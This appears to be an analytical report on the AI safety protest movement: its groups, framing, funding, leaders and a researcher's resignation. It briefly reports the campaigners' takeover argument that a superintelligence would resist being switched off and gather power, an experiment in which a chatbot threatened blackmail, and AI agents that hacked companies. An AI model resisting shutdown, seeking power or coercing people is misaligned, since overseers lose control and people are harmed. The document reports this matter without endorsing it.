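# Public advocacy for AI safety: its leaders, their motives and how campaigners keep going

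## The campaigns, what they ask for and who takes part

Public advocacy for AI safety is the effort to get citizens and governments to halt, ban or tightly control the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence. It took shape in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT gave the public its first close look at the technology. Supporters march, hand out leaflets, write to legislators and ask to meet them. Most of the organisers take part because they think AI could kill everyone. The movement is small. Its biggest march so far, in London in November 2026, drew between several hundred and a thousand people.

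A few terms recur. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a given level, so someone with "short timelines" may expect superintelligence within a few years. A pause is a halt to developing the most capable general AI systems, usually proposed under an international treaty. During a pause, people would keep the chatbots they already have. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, says in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that he only wants companies "not to develop the next generation of AI".

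Campaigners argue, roughly, that engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line but train it on enormous amounts of data, so they understand its workings poorly and cannot fully predict its behaviour. PauseAI goes further, stating on its website that nobody will be able to control such systems. If training leaves a system with aims slightly different from those its makers intended, people can notice and fix the problem as long as they are cleverer than the system. A superintelligence would have reason to stop them, because nearly any aim is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more money, computers and power. People would lose that contest and might die as a side effect. A 33-year-old marcher named Chris gave a version of this argument in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, an Albanian-language report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, while admitting that it sounds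 like science fiction. Campaigners also argue that no company or country will stop alone, because each fears falling behind, so they demand a treaty. Many AI researchers reject one step or another of the argument, and Foot notes that some sceptics suspect the warnings are marketing.

### The groups and their demands

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Now a federation of more than fifteen national groups, it wants a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it. The fullest account of its thinking is da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal from around June 2026. Fournes runs the organisation, so the appeal's claims of success need some discounting. They call the pause a means rather than the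 goal and would back a better one if they found it. But they argue that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options".

Da Rui and Fournes support protest because they think it can supply public pressure that policy experts cannot. At a conference that PauseAI held in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes see this as typical: a politician can believe everything in a briefing and still do nothing because no voter has raised the subject. PauseAI therefore uses its marches to show politicians that voters care about the issue. It keeps them peaceful and, by its own description, mainstream.

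PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore. Its development director, Alvaro Cuba, said in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's appeal that it had three employees, including himself. It mainly sends volunteers to meet congressional staff in the members' home districts. Elmore also publicly names people who work at AI companies and tells them they are doing wrong.

Activists formed Stop AI in Oakland, California, in 2024. Unlike PauseAI, which wants a pause, it wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as a person. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. Another group, Stop the AI Race, calls for an end to the AI race and holds rallies in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

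Other organisations in the movement mostly do work other than street protest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, wrote the March 2023 open letter that brought the idea of a pause into public debate. ControlAI briefs politicians. According to da Rui and Fournes, both ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft proposals for governing advanced AI. MIRI spent most of its history on technical research. Its best-known contribution to the public campaign is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares. PauseAI groups held their own events to promote the book.

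### Neighbouring causes

Technical safety researchers share the campaigners' worry, but they look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, or to catch the systems when they don't. Many of them work inside the companies that the campaigners picket. Relations are not always hostile. One PauseAI volunteer in Australia told a researcher in a comment thread that the chapter's meetings with politicians would not work without technical research to point to.

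The line between extinction-risk groups and campaigns on AI's present harms is less clear, and news reports often miss it. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, data centres and harm to marginalised groups, but not extinction, and calls for democratic oversight. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched in August 2026, set out to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI", according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). But it also demands a freeze on AI development, which is close to what PauseAI wants, and an organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke at its San Francisco rally.

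PauseAI's own members have the same mix of concerns. An organiser of the Australian chapter estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances, though the chapter focuses its message to politicians on extinction. The federation also deliberately linked these concerns in a 2026 campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with unemployment and leads on to catastrophe.

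### From the 2023 letter to the London marches

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but the laboratories did not pause.

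Small street protests followed within weeks. PauseAI held its first demonstration in May 2023, when a handful of people stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Only Miller and the man who organised it attended the first one in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office the same year. PauseAI then timed its protests to coincide with international AI summits. It protested around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and in thirteen countries on 13 May 2024, before the summit in Seoul. In 2025 the group held its first training conference for organisers, and its British chapter published an open letter to Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, signed by 60 policymakers.

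The crowds grew in 2026. In February marchers in London walked from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta to demand that company heads publicly support a pause. Da Rui and Fournes put the turnout at 300 and Anadolu at more than 300. PauseAI organised the march with groups that campaign on present harms, so not all the marchers came because of extinction risk. In July hundreds of people went from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hunter (2026), in *Photos*. In August students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours. Wilkins reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026) that the occupation ended when 13 students were removed.

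The turning point in Britain came in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. The news was already full of AI agents that had hacked companies. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. On 15 September, campaigners gathered at the gates of Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) links that protest to an Anthropic researcher's estimate that there is a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. The surge did not reach everywhere. Two days later, Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters at one of the technology industry's largest conferences.

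On 20 October Irreplaceable held its "Freeze AI Now" walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. This was far more widespread than any protest the extinction-risk groups have held in the United States, but the San Francisco rally, outside OpenAI's office, again drew about two dozen people.

PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November, and reports differ on how many people took part. The Albanian report and Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, published in Turkish the next day, both put the crowd in the "hundreds". *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, gives close to a thousand, most of them young. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) also gives around 1,000 and adds that PauseAI called the rally its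 largest to date. None of these reports cites an independent count. A crowd somewhat short of a thousand would fit them all, and would still be two or three times the size of February's.

Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds more took the same route behind giant satirical heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills names the organisers as Pull The Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion, not PauseAI. Data centres and their energy use were prominent among the complaints, though some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us". It is unknown how many of the marchers came because of extinction risk, so the full attendance should not be counted towards that movement. PauseAI's Swedish branch demonstrated in Stockholm on the same day. Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of Swedish press reports, puts attendance there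 at several hundred.

### Money

PauseAI reports that the whole federation has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, an average of under $200,000 a year. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that $300,000 a year would sustain the executive team, that about $1 million would let them grow as planned, and that their existing money would run out in October 2026. It is unclear whether the global organisation found new funding. National groups were active after that date, including in London and Stockholm, but some have their own resources. The French chapter, for example, has more than a hundred paying members and pays its own staff.

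The field as a whole was still short of money in late November, when Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, and is not a neutral judge, but far more money has gone into electoral politics. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that by October pro-safety committees had also become a major funding force in the American midterm elections. Very little of the money for AI safety politics seems to have reached grassroots campaigners.

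### Worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment

The sociologist Charles Tilly held that a movement makes politicians take notice by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. This means that its members look serious, want the same thing, are numerous and will make some sacrifices to get it. Da Rui and Fournes use this as a working model for PauseAI, so it is fair to judge PauseAI by it.

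The movement does well on worthiness, mostly by borrowing other people's standing. Stuart Russell gave the main speech at the Brussels conference, and 152 professors signed a statement by the German chapter in favour of red lines for AI. Foot reports that in September Louise Haigh, deputy to the British prime minister, told a trade union congress that ministers should take seriously what leading AI developers were warning about, though she was deferring to those developers rather than to protesters. Arrests and hunger strikes may make the movement look less worthy, and PauseAI lists being taken for Luddites among the ways it could fail.

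The campaigns are only partly united. PauseAI holds its chapters to a common message through a charter and a brand licence that it can withdraw, but it has no such control over PauseAI US. One commenter on the appeal accused Elmore of vicious personal attacks on others in AI safety, himself included, and objected to the global body's account of how the two organisations were once linked. Cuba defended her posts as a counterweight to the praise people receive when they join AI companies. Another commenter said the public will credit or blame both organisations for what either does, whatever the disclaimers. Groups across the wider field agree on a looser aim. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA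 and the Congress of Christian Leaders. That range is impressive, but a teachers' union can sign such a text without believing that extinction is likely.

The campaigns' weak point is how few people take part. If tens of thousands of people did join PauseAI UK in September, at most about one in twenty of them marched in November. Far more people sympathise. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points to large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia who think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but adds that the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

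A few campaigners are highly committed. Fournes worked for PauseAI full-time and unpaid for two years. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who appears in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, put her degree on hold to volunteer because she thinks extinction could come within two years. Most participants give less, and many are new to politics. The Australian chapter's founders include a maths teacher with no political connections and an IT worker who spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, then heard from the politician's staff that no constituent had ever raised AI. PauseAI has since built a tool that lets a supporter send such an email in under a minute. The tool helps more people write, but legislators can infer little about commitment from emails sent this way. The Australian chapter now also offers to send an experienced volunteer to a newcomer's first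 meeting.

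## How campaigners describe the danger and the remedy

Sociologists use the word "frame" for the explanation campaigners give when they ask people to join them. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide the work of building a frame into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and who is to blame, prognostic framing proposes a solution and a plan for reaching it, and motivational framing gives people a reason to act. To judge by results, AI campaigners find the last task the hardest. Most people already tell pollsters that AI is advancing too fast, but hardly any of them do anything about it.

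Benford had earlier studied how American campaigners against nuclear weapons motivated themselves and their recruits. The campaigners gave four kinds of reason: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and taking part was right. But those who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was became less sure that they could do anything about it, and they made up for this by talking more about duty.

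### What makes a frame convincing

According to Benford and Snow, people find a frame convincing if it is credible and bears on their own lives. Credibility depends partly on who is speaking, so PauseAI reminds readers that Nobel laureates share its fears. It also depends on whether campaigners act as though they believe their own claims. This is awkward for AI safety, because people worried about the technology helped found some of the companies now building it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, who compared this to the three biggest oil companies all having founders who were very worried about climate change. In that case, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong".

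A credible frame also needs evidence that people can point to, which is harder to find for extinction than for other harms. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast into their premises, then paired optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 82% of the paired arguments contradicted each other, against 37% on jobs. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the danger is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ over how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not the general public, but if the public divides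 the same way, campaigners gain little by insisting that extinction would be terrible and have to persuade people about something that has not happened yet.

A frame is relevant to people's lives if it appeals to values that matter to them, matches their daily experience and resembles stories they already know. Nearly everyone values survival, but nobody has experienced a machine takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* supply a story, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) worry in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such films make the danger look like fiction.

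Polletta and Chen (2011) add that clear, focused and coherent frames persuade more people. For example, blaming service providers for bad conditions in shelters is clearer than blaming the government for homelessness. PauseAI's single demand fits this advice, and its leaders expect a precise demand to make the movement harder for opponents to capture. But much of this theory is still hypothesis. Benford and Snow say that many of the links should hold, and they knew of few studies of frames that had failed.

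### Blame, remedies and reasons to act

The campaigns agree that superintelligence could kill everyone but disagree about who is at fault. Da Rui and Fournes think that some companies and governments don't know about the danger. Others know but feel trapped, because they believe the race is inevitable and that things would go worse if they dropped out. A third group is reckless enough to gamble everyone's lives to win. PauseAI therefore wants to inform those who don't know, show those who feel trapped that cooperation is possible, and bind the reckless with a treaty.

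PauseAI US is less forgiving. Elmore holds individual employees responsible, and one of her staff said this includes the companies' sales and design teams, since they too could work elsewhere. The global PauseAI organization has now withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* complained that Elmore sometimes condemns people without enough argument to persuade a neutral reader. Peace groups in the 1980s similarly disagreed about whether to blame the arms industry, capitalism, runaway technology or the superpowers.

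Yudkowsky and Soares put much less weight on blame. They use "anyone" in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they think a careful company would cause the same disaster as a careless one. Yudkowsky had already written in *TIME* in 2023 that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI "under present conditions", he expects everyone on Earth to die. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, sees ignorance as a large part of the problem, and describes a "massive awareness gap with the public" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

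Benford and Snow observe that a diagnosis limits which remedies look reasonable, and this explains much of the difference between a pause and a ban. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a halt "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control", which makes sense only if safety is achievable. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a defence of the group's blockades, puts the long-term risk of extinction above 99%. At those odds a few years' delay would achieve little, so a permanent ban is the natural demand. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which would leave weaker systems alone.

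The groups also give people different reasons to act. PauseAI appeals mainly to democratic rights. It argues that a handful of companies are racing ahead without the world's consent, and that people should be able to stop them. Someone can accept this without thinking extinction is likely. ControlAI appeals to self-defence. It has worked with online creators on videos such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". That title also implies that action can work and will take almost no time. PauseAI US relies more on duty, at least when it tells AI company employees that their work is morally wrong.

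Da Rui and Fournes would like campaigners to appeal more to people's self-interest. They suspect that much of the public sees AI safety as an abstract cause on behalf of future generations. They believe that, historically, movements have grown faster when people were defending themselves rather than others.

### PauseAI's route to a treaty

PauseAI's theory of change, which da Rui and Fournes set out in June 2026, begins with a politician who believes a briefing but does nothing. In their example, she sits in the European Parliament, and acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting. If her constituents had spent the past six months writing to her about AI, the same briefing would give her a position she could defend to colleagues.

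Da Rui and Fournes compare a politician who privately worries about AI to someone choosing a restaurant for a date. A crowded, mediocre place is safer than an empty one with a wonderful reputation, because nobody gets blamed for following the crowd. Such politicians keep quiet for the same reason. A visible constituency makes it safe for them to speak, and each one who speaks makes it easier for others to follow.

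Some governments then begin to regulate AI, perhaps as a matter of national security, and each one that does makes it harder for the others to hold out. Eventually an event shocks the public, and people rush to take part. Da Rui and Fournes call this the "moment of the whirlwind", a term they take from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. For a short time, things that were politically impossible become possible, but only a movement that already exists can take advantage. If experts have prepared the rules by then and enough senior figures agree that a pause is responsible, governments can sign a treaty. PauseAI leaves the expert work mostly to other groups and concentrates on raising public demand, building political will in several countries and preparing for the shock.

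PauseAI's standing web page describes the core political problem as a lack of information and emotional understanding, whereas da Rui and Fournes describe a politician who understands well enough but lacks an incentive to act. The page also offers a second route, through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train advanced AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so a halt at any one of these companies would halt the industry.

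A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's appeal objected that the American executive had recently banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without a constituency, but replied that a later executive could undo such a ban just as quickly. Fournes added that a lasting treaty would have to survive years of lobbying. This is a fair answer, but in giving it Fournes abandoned the simpler claim that politicians need public pressure before they will act.

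Geography is a bigger difficulty. The most advanced AI comes from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, and PauseAI's federation has no organised presence in either. Another commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely if American policymakers pushed for it rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers replied that their country has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China, and that non-aligned countries can make proposals that neither power would see as surrender. One of the volunteers at first gave a pause treaty about a 15% chance and has since raised his estimate, though it is still well below 50%.

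The surge in sign-ups to PauseAI UK in September 2026 was close to a test of the theory. A shock brought a rush of interest, much as the theory predicts, but few of the new supporters marched in November. This suggests that attracting sudden interest is easier than turning it into a constituency that politicians can see.

### The belief that nobody can stop the race

Da Rui and Fournes call the belief that "a pause is impossible" self-fulfilling, because if everyone thinks the race will go on whatever they do, nobody tries to stop it. They say much the same about China. American hawks argue that the United States must race because China will, and China responds in kind.

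A small model shows when such a belief could be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies each choose whether to stop or race. Each values the outcome at 4 if both stop, 3 if it races while the other stops, 2 if both race, and 0 if it stops alone. If a company thinks its rival will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stopping is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that expect a race will therefore race, even though each would prefer that both stop.

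Now suppose racing alone is worth 5, because the winner would gain an enormous advantage. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. Changing the company's expectations therefore won't help, and somebody has to make it stop.

Da Rui and Fournes describe some companies and governments as trapped and others as reckless. The trapped ones resemble players who value racing alone at 3, while the reckless ones value it at 5. The claim about self-fulfilling belief can be true only of the trapped ones, and it is unclear how many of the important players are trapped.

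The evidence is mixed on whether governments would slow AI development. Leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk, and in 2025 China added loss of control to the dangers tracked in its official safety framework. But China is also reportedly planning to spend $295 billion on data centres. PauseAI concedes on its website that politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow down because of the economic and strategic benefits. It cites the treaties on blinding laser weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as proof that governments can stop a technology. Those treaties do show that it is possible, but da Rui and Fournes accept that the incentives to carry on are unusually strong with AI.

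The claim is more convincing when applied to ordinary citizens. People who think the outcome is fixed have little reason to write to politicians, and politicians who receive too few letters are free to do nothing. But persuading citizens that a pause is possible would remove only one of several obstacles. Da Rui and Fournes seem to recognise this, since they call the story of an inevitable race only partly self-fulfilling.

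### Extinction first or jobs first

Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about whether to open with that risk. Some would rather start with harms that people already notice, such as job losses, and raise extinction later or not at all.

The main argument for starting with present harms is that it can recruit more people. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and cares most about extinction, told Transformer that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the people whom AI already hurts will fight hardest. He blames lost jobs, surveillance and extinction risk alike on unaccountable investors and executives with too much power. Benford and Snow report a hypothesis that supports this approach: the more problems a frame covers, the more kinds of people it can recruit, provided that campaigners can plausibly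 connect the problems.

PauseAI tried to make that connection in its 2026 jobs campaign. Its *AI is not just coming for your job* opens with OpenAI's stated aim of building systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It then turns to machines that decide who gets a loan or bail, systems that their makers cannot control, and finally extinction. It still ends by demanding a pause until developers can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. In France the campaign produced an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers, demonstrations in three cities and six partner organisations. These figures do not show how many of the people who came because of jobs went on to worry about extinction.

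The Future of Life Institute went further in its American advertising. In *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign*, the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, talks about jobs, private life and young people's minds.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this approach will backfire, because a movement that takes up everybody's complaints may end up with laws on child safety and data centres but none on extinction. He also fears that a badly run popular movement would damage the field's main assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. Research on other movements partly supports him. When groups broadened their message to cover new issues, their members sometimes ended up fighting over purity and turf.

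After about a year of thinking about it, one PauseAI organiser decided that extinction should be at the front of everything the group does, even when a protest concerns something smaller. At a demonstration over safety commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, for instance, campaigners used placards, speeches and a comic sketch to explain that the broken promises mattered because of the risk of extinction. The organiser had previously expected recruits to join over other complaints and later come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But the recruits did not arrive. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art, and nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention.

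Experience in Australia suggests the opposite, at least on recruitment. The director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of recruits care much less about extinction, but he was describing people who had already joined. Such people may be more likely to join unprompted than to respond to outreach. The estimate is one organiser's impression, and he gave it as a warning because he thinks there is a real risk that PauseAI will turn into a general anti-AI group.

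PauseAI's British chapter prefers to let recruits select themselves, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Its focus on future AI "naturally funnels people concerned about those risks into our ranks", and it expects to grow mainly because of AI progress itself. Yet it organised the London march of February 2026 with Pull the Plug, and the two groups took part in equal numbers. Da Rui and Fournes report that at the assembly afterwards, people who had come because of present harms converged on the demand for a pause "of their own accord". A marcher who was there disputed this, saying that people at each table had listed their worries, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march began. The marcher also complained that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned extinction.

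### Tests of the messages

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who campaign on AI risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Forcing a choice stops people from rating every message highly. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

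Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, and more consistently, while those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. They admit they have not tested these explanations on AI. They think campaigners should win support by talking about everyday harms, then use that support to obtain laws that also cover catastrophes. For example, anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability. They accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Even if the plan worked, it would not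 produce a pause.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw. A ranking shows which message people prefer, so the lowest of six could still persuade many of them. With only three messages per theme, one weak sentence can lower a whole theme's ranking, as happened with mental health. The researchers also didn't follow anyone to see whether they acted. In focus groups, people worried a lot about their jobs but rarely saw politics as the answer, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. Concern about losing control of AI is already common, at around 60% in various polls, close to the 57% who worried about jobs in Seismic's survey of five countries. Transformer and The Philadelphia Inquirer both report that the public ranks existential risk last, but they rely on Seismic too, so they don't confirm the result independently.

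Some campaigners have also found that talking about death draws interest. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, released one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which referred to a detail in the company's paper, and it then reached 10 million views. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade, says that strangers in bars and airports want to hear more when he tells them "I think we might all die". Neither example shows that anyone then joined a campaign.

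The sign-ups to PauseAI UK in September 2026 are better evidence, because people took at least a small step after hearing a warning about extinction. The warning came from someone who had just left a leading AI company, at a time when AI was already doing visible damage. A survey of one-line messages a year earlier could not have measured the effect of the speaker's background or of that damage.

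## What vocal leaders do and why people listen to them

The people who signed up to PauseAI UK in September 2026 had just heard a warning from Jacob Coxon, who held no position in any campaign and had been almost unknown outside the AI industry a week earlier. Others speak for the movement because they wrote its best-known book, won a Nobel Prize or run one of its offices. The public's reasons for trusting these speakers, or for losing that trust, differ from one speaker to another.

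*Leadership in Social Movements* (2004), by the sociologists Aldon Morris and Suzanne Staggenborg, defines leaders as people who make a movement's strategic decisions and inspire and organise others to take part. Coxon is a vocal leader only in a looser sense. He speaks publicly for the cause and others act on his words, but he made no decisions on the movement's behalf.

A campaign's leaders have to, between them, state its argument, get scientists to vouch for it, organise volunteers and negotiate with governments. It also helps if some visibly give something up. Few people can do all of this well. Morris and Staggenborg point out that much of a leader's work is intellectual, such as writing, debating and talking to reporters, which is one reason leaders tend to be better educated than their followers. They also favour teams over lone leaders. Marshall Ganz studied how a small union of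 Californian farm workers, led by Cesar Chavez, succeeded in the 1960s where a richer rival failed. He partly credited a leadership team whose members had varied backgrounds and kept arguing about strategy.

### Personal, official and scientific authority

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, identified three reasons people accept somebody's authority without being forced to. The first is the office a person holds. People follow a tax inspector's instructions because of the post, and they will follow the next inspector's for the same reason. The second is charisma, Weber's term for the exceptional gifts that followers see in a person. Someone with no prior standing can gain charismatic authority, but it lasts only as long as followers keep seeing proof of the gift, and a successor does not automatically inherit it. The third is tradition, which a movement that began in 2023 is too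 new to have.

Yudkowsky comes closest to the charismatic type. He has no university degree and MIRI is a small institute, so his position gives strangers little reason to believe him. His influence comes from more than two decades of writing that persuaded readers, some of whom now work in AI safety. Leading by argument has the advantage that anyone convinced by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can repeat the reasoning to a friend without mentioning Yudkowsky or Soares. But a reader who rejects one step of the reasoning has no other reason to defer to them.

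Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have the standing that Yudkowsky lacks. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024. People who cannot follow the technical argument can still infer that the two men are unlikely to fear AI out of ignorance. Their authority does not fit Weber's categories well, because institutions award the prizes but the person keeps the standing.

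It is also fragile, because experts disagree. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the danger is overstated. Scientists also do not always want what campaigners want. Hinton didn't sign the 2023 letter asking for a pause, arguing that China would carry on if America stopped. In October 2025 he and Bengio both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, which is much closer to the campaigners' position.

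Holly Elmore and Maxime Fournes lead mainly by organising. Volunteers listen to them because they decide what a protest is about, whom to lobby and how to spend the money. Fournes's authority comes mostly from being chief executive of PauseAI, and a successor would take over most of it. Elmore also has a formal role, as head of PauseAI US, but many people follow her because she is blunt, and she could not pass that part of her authority on to a successor.

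Organisers also depend on people the public never sees. In her study of the American civil rights movement, the sociologist Belinda Robnett called them "bridge leaders". They connected famous spokesmen to local communities and talked frightened people into taking part, and most of them were women. Experienced volunteers do similar work when they go with newcomers to their first meeting with an Australian politician.

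Connor Leahy is more of a negotiator. He co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built open language models, ran the AI safety company Conjecture until 2026, and is now ControlAI's US director. He attended the Bletchley Park summit and has testified before the Canadian House of Commons. His technical background probably helps him get into such meetings, but a negotiator also needs people outside who worry the politicians, and Leahy relies on the rest of the movement for that.

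### Jacob Coxon's resignation

People who leave AI companies have authority because they have worked on the systems, know what their colleagues say in private, and often give up money to speak. Several had spoken out before Coxon. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page letter with footnotes and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig announced her departure from OpenAI in a *New York Times* article against advertising in ChatGPT.

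Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On the evening of 8 September he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also asked staff at AI companies to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

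The software blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. One person can account for several views, so these figures don't show how many people read the thread.

Coxon gave more detail in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the day after he resigned. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his equity would have vested, so he could no longer profit from making the company's technology sound powerful. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which leaves some room for suspicion, though a campaign that halted the development of advanced AI would presumably reduce its value.

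He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. Although the headline called him a whistleblower, he had not exposed any wrongdoing and was mainly testifying that the people who build these systems are afraid of them.

His colleagues largely confirmed this. Nolan (2026) reported the next morning, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both worked at Anthropic, had publicly backed the warning. Hubinger also put the chance of human extinction this decade at more than 10%. Then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he mostly agreed with Coxon, while setting out how the company would go on developing AI. After that reply, it was hard to dismiss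 Coxon as one disgruntled employee. Whether a careful company can make the race safer is partly a factual question, so Paddo goes a little too far in concluding that Coxon and Amodei never disagreed about the facts.

### Why the warning spread, and whether somebody planned it

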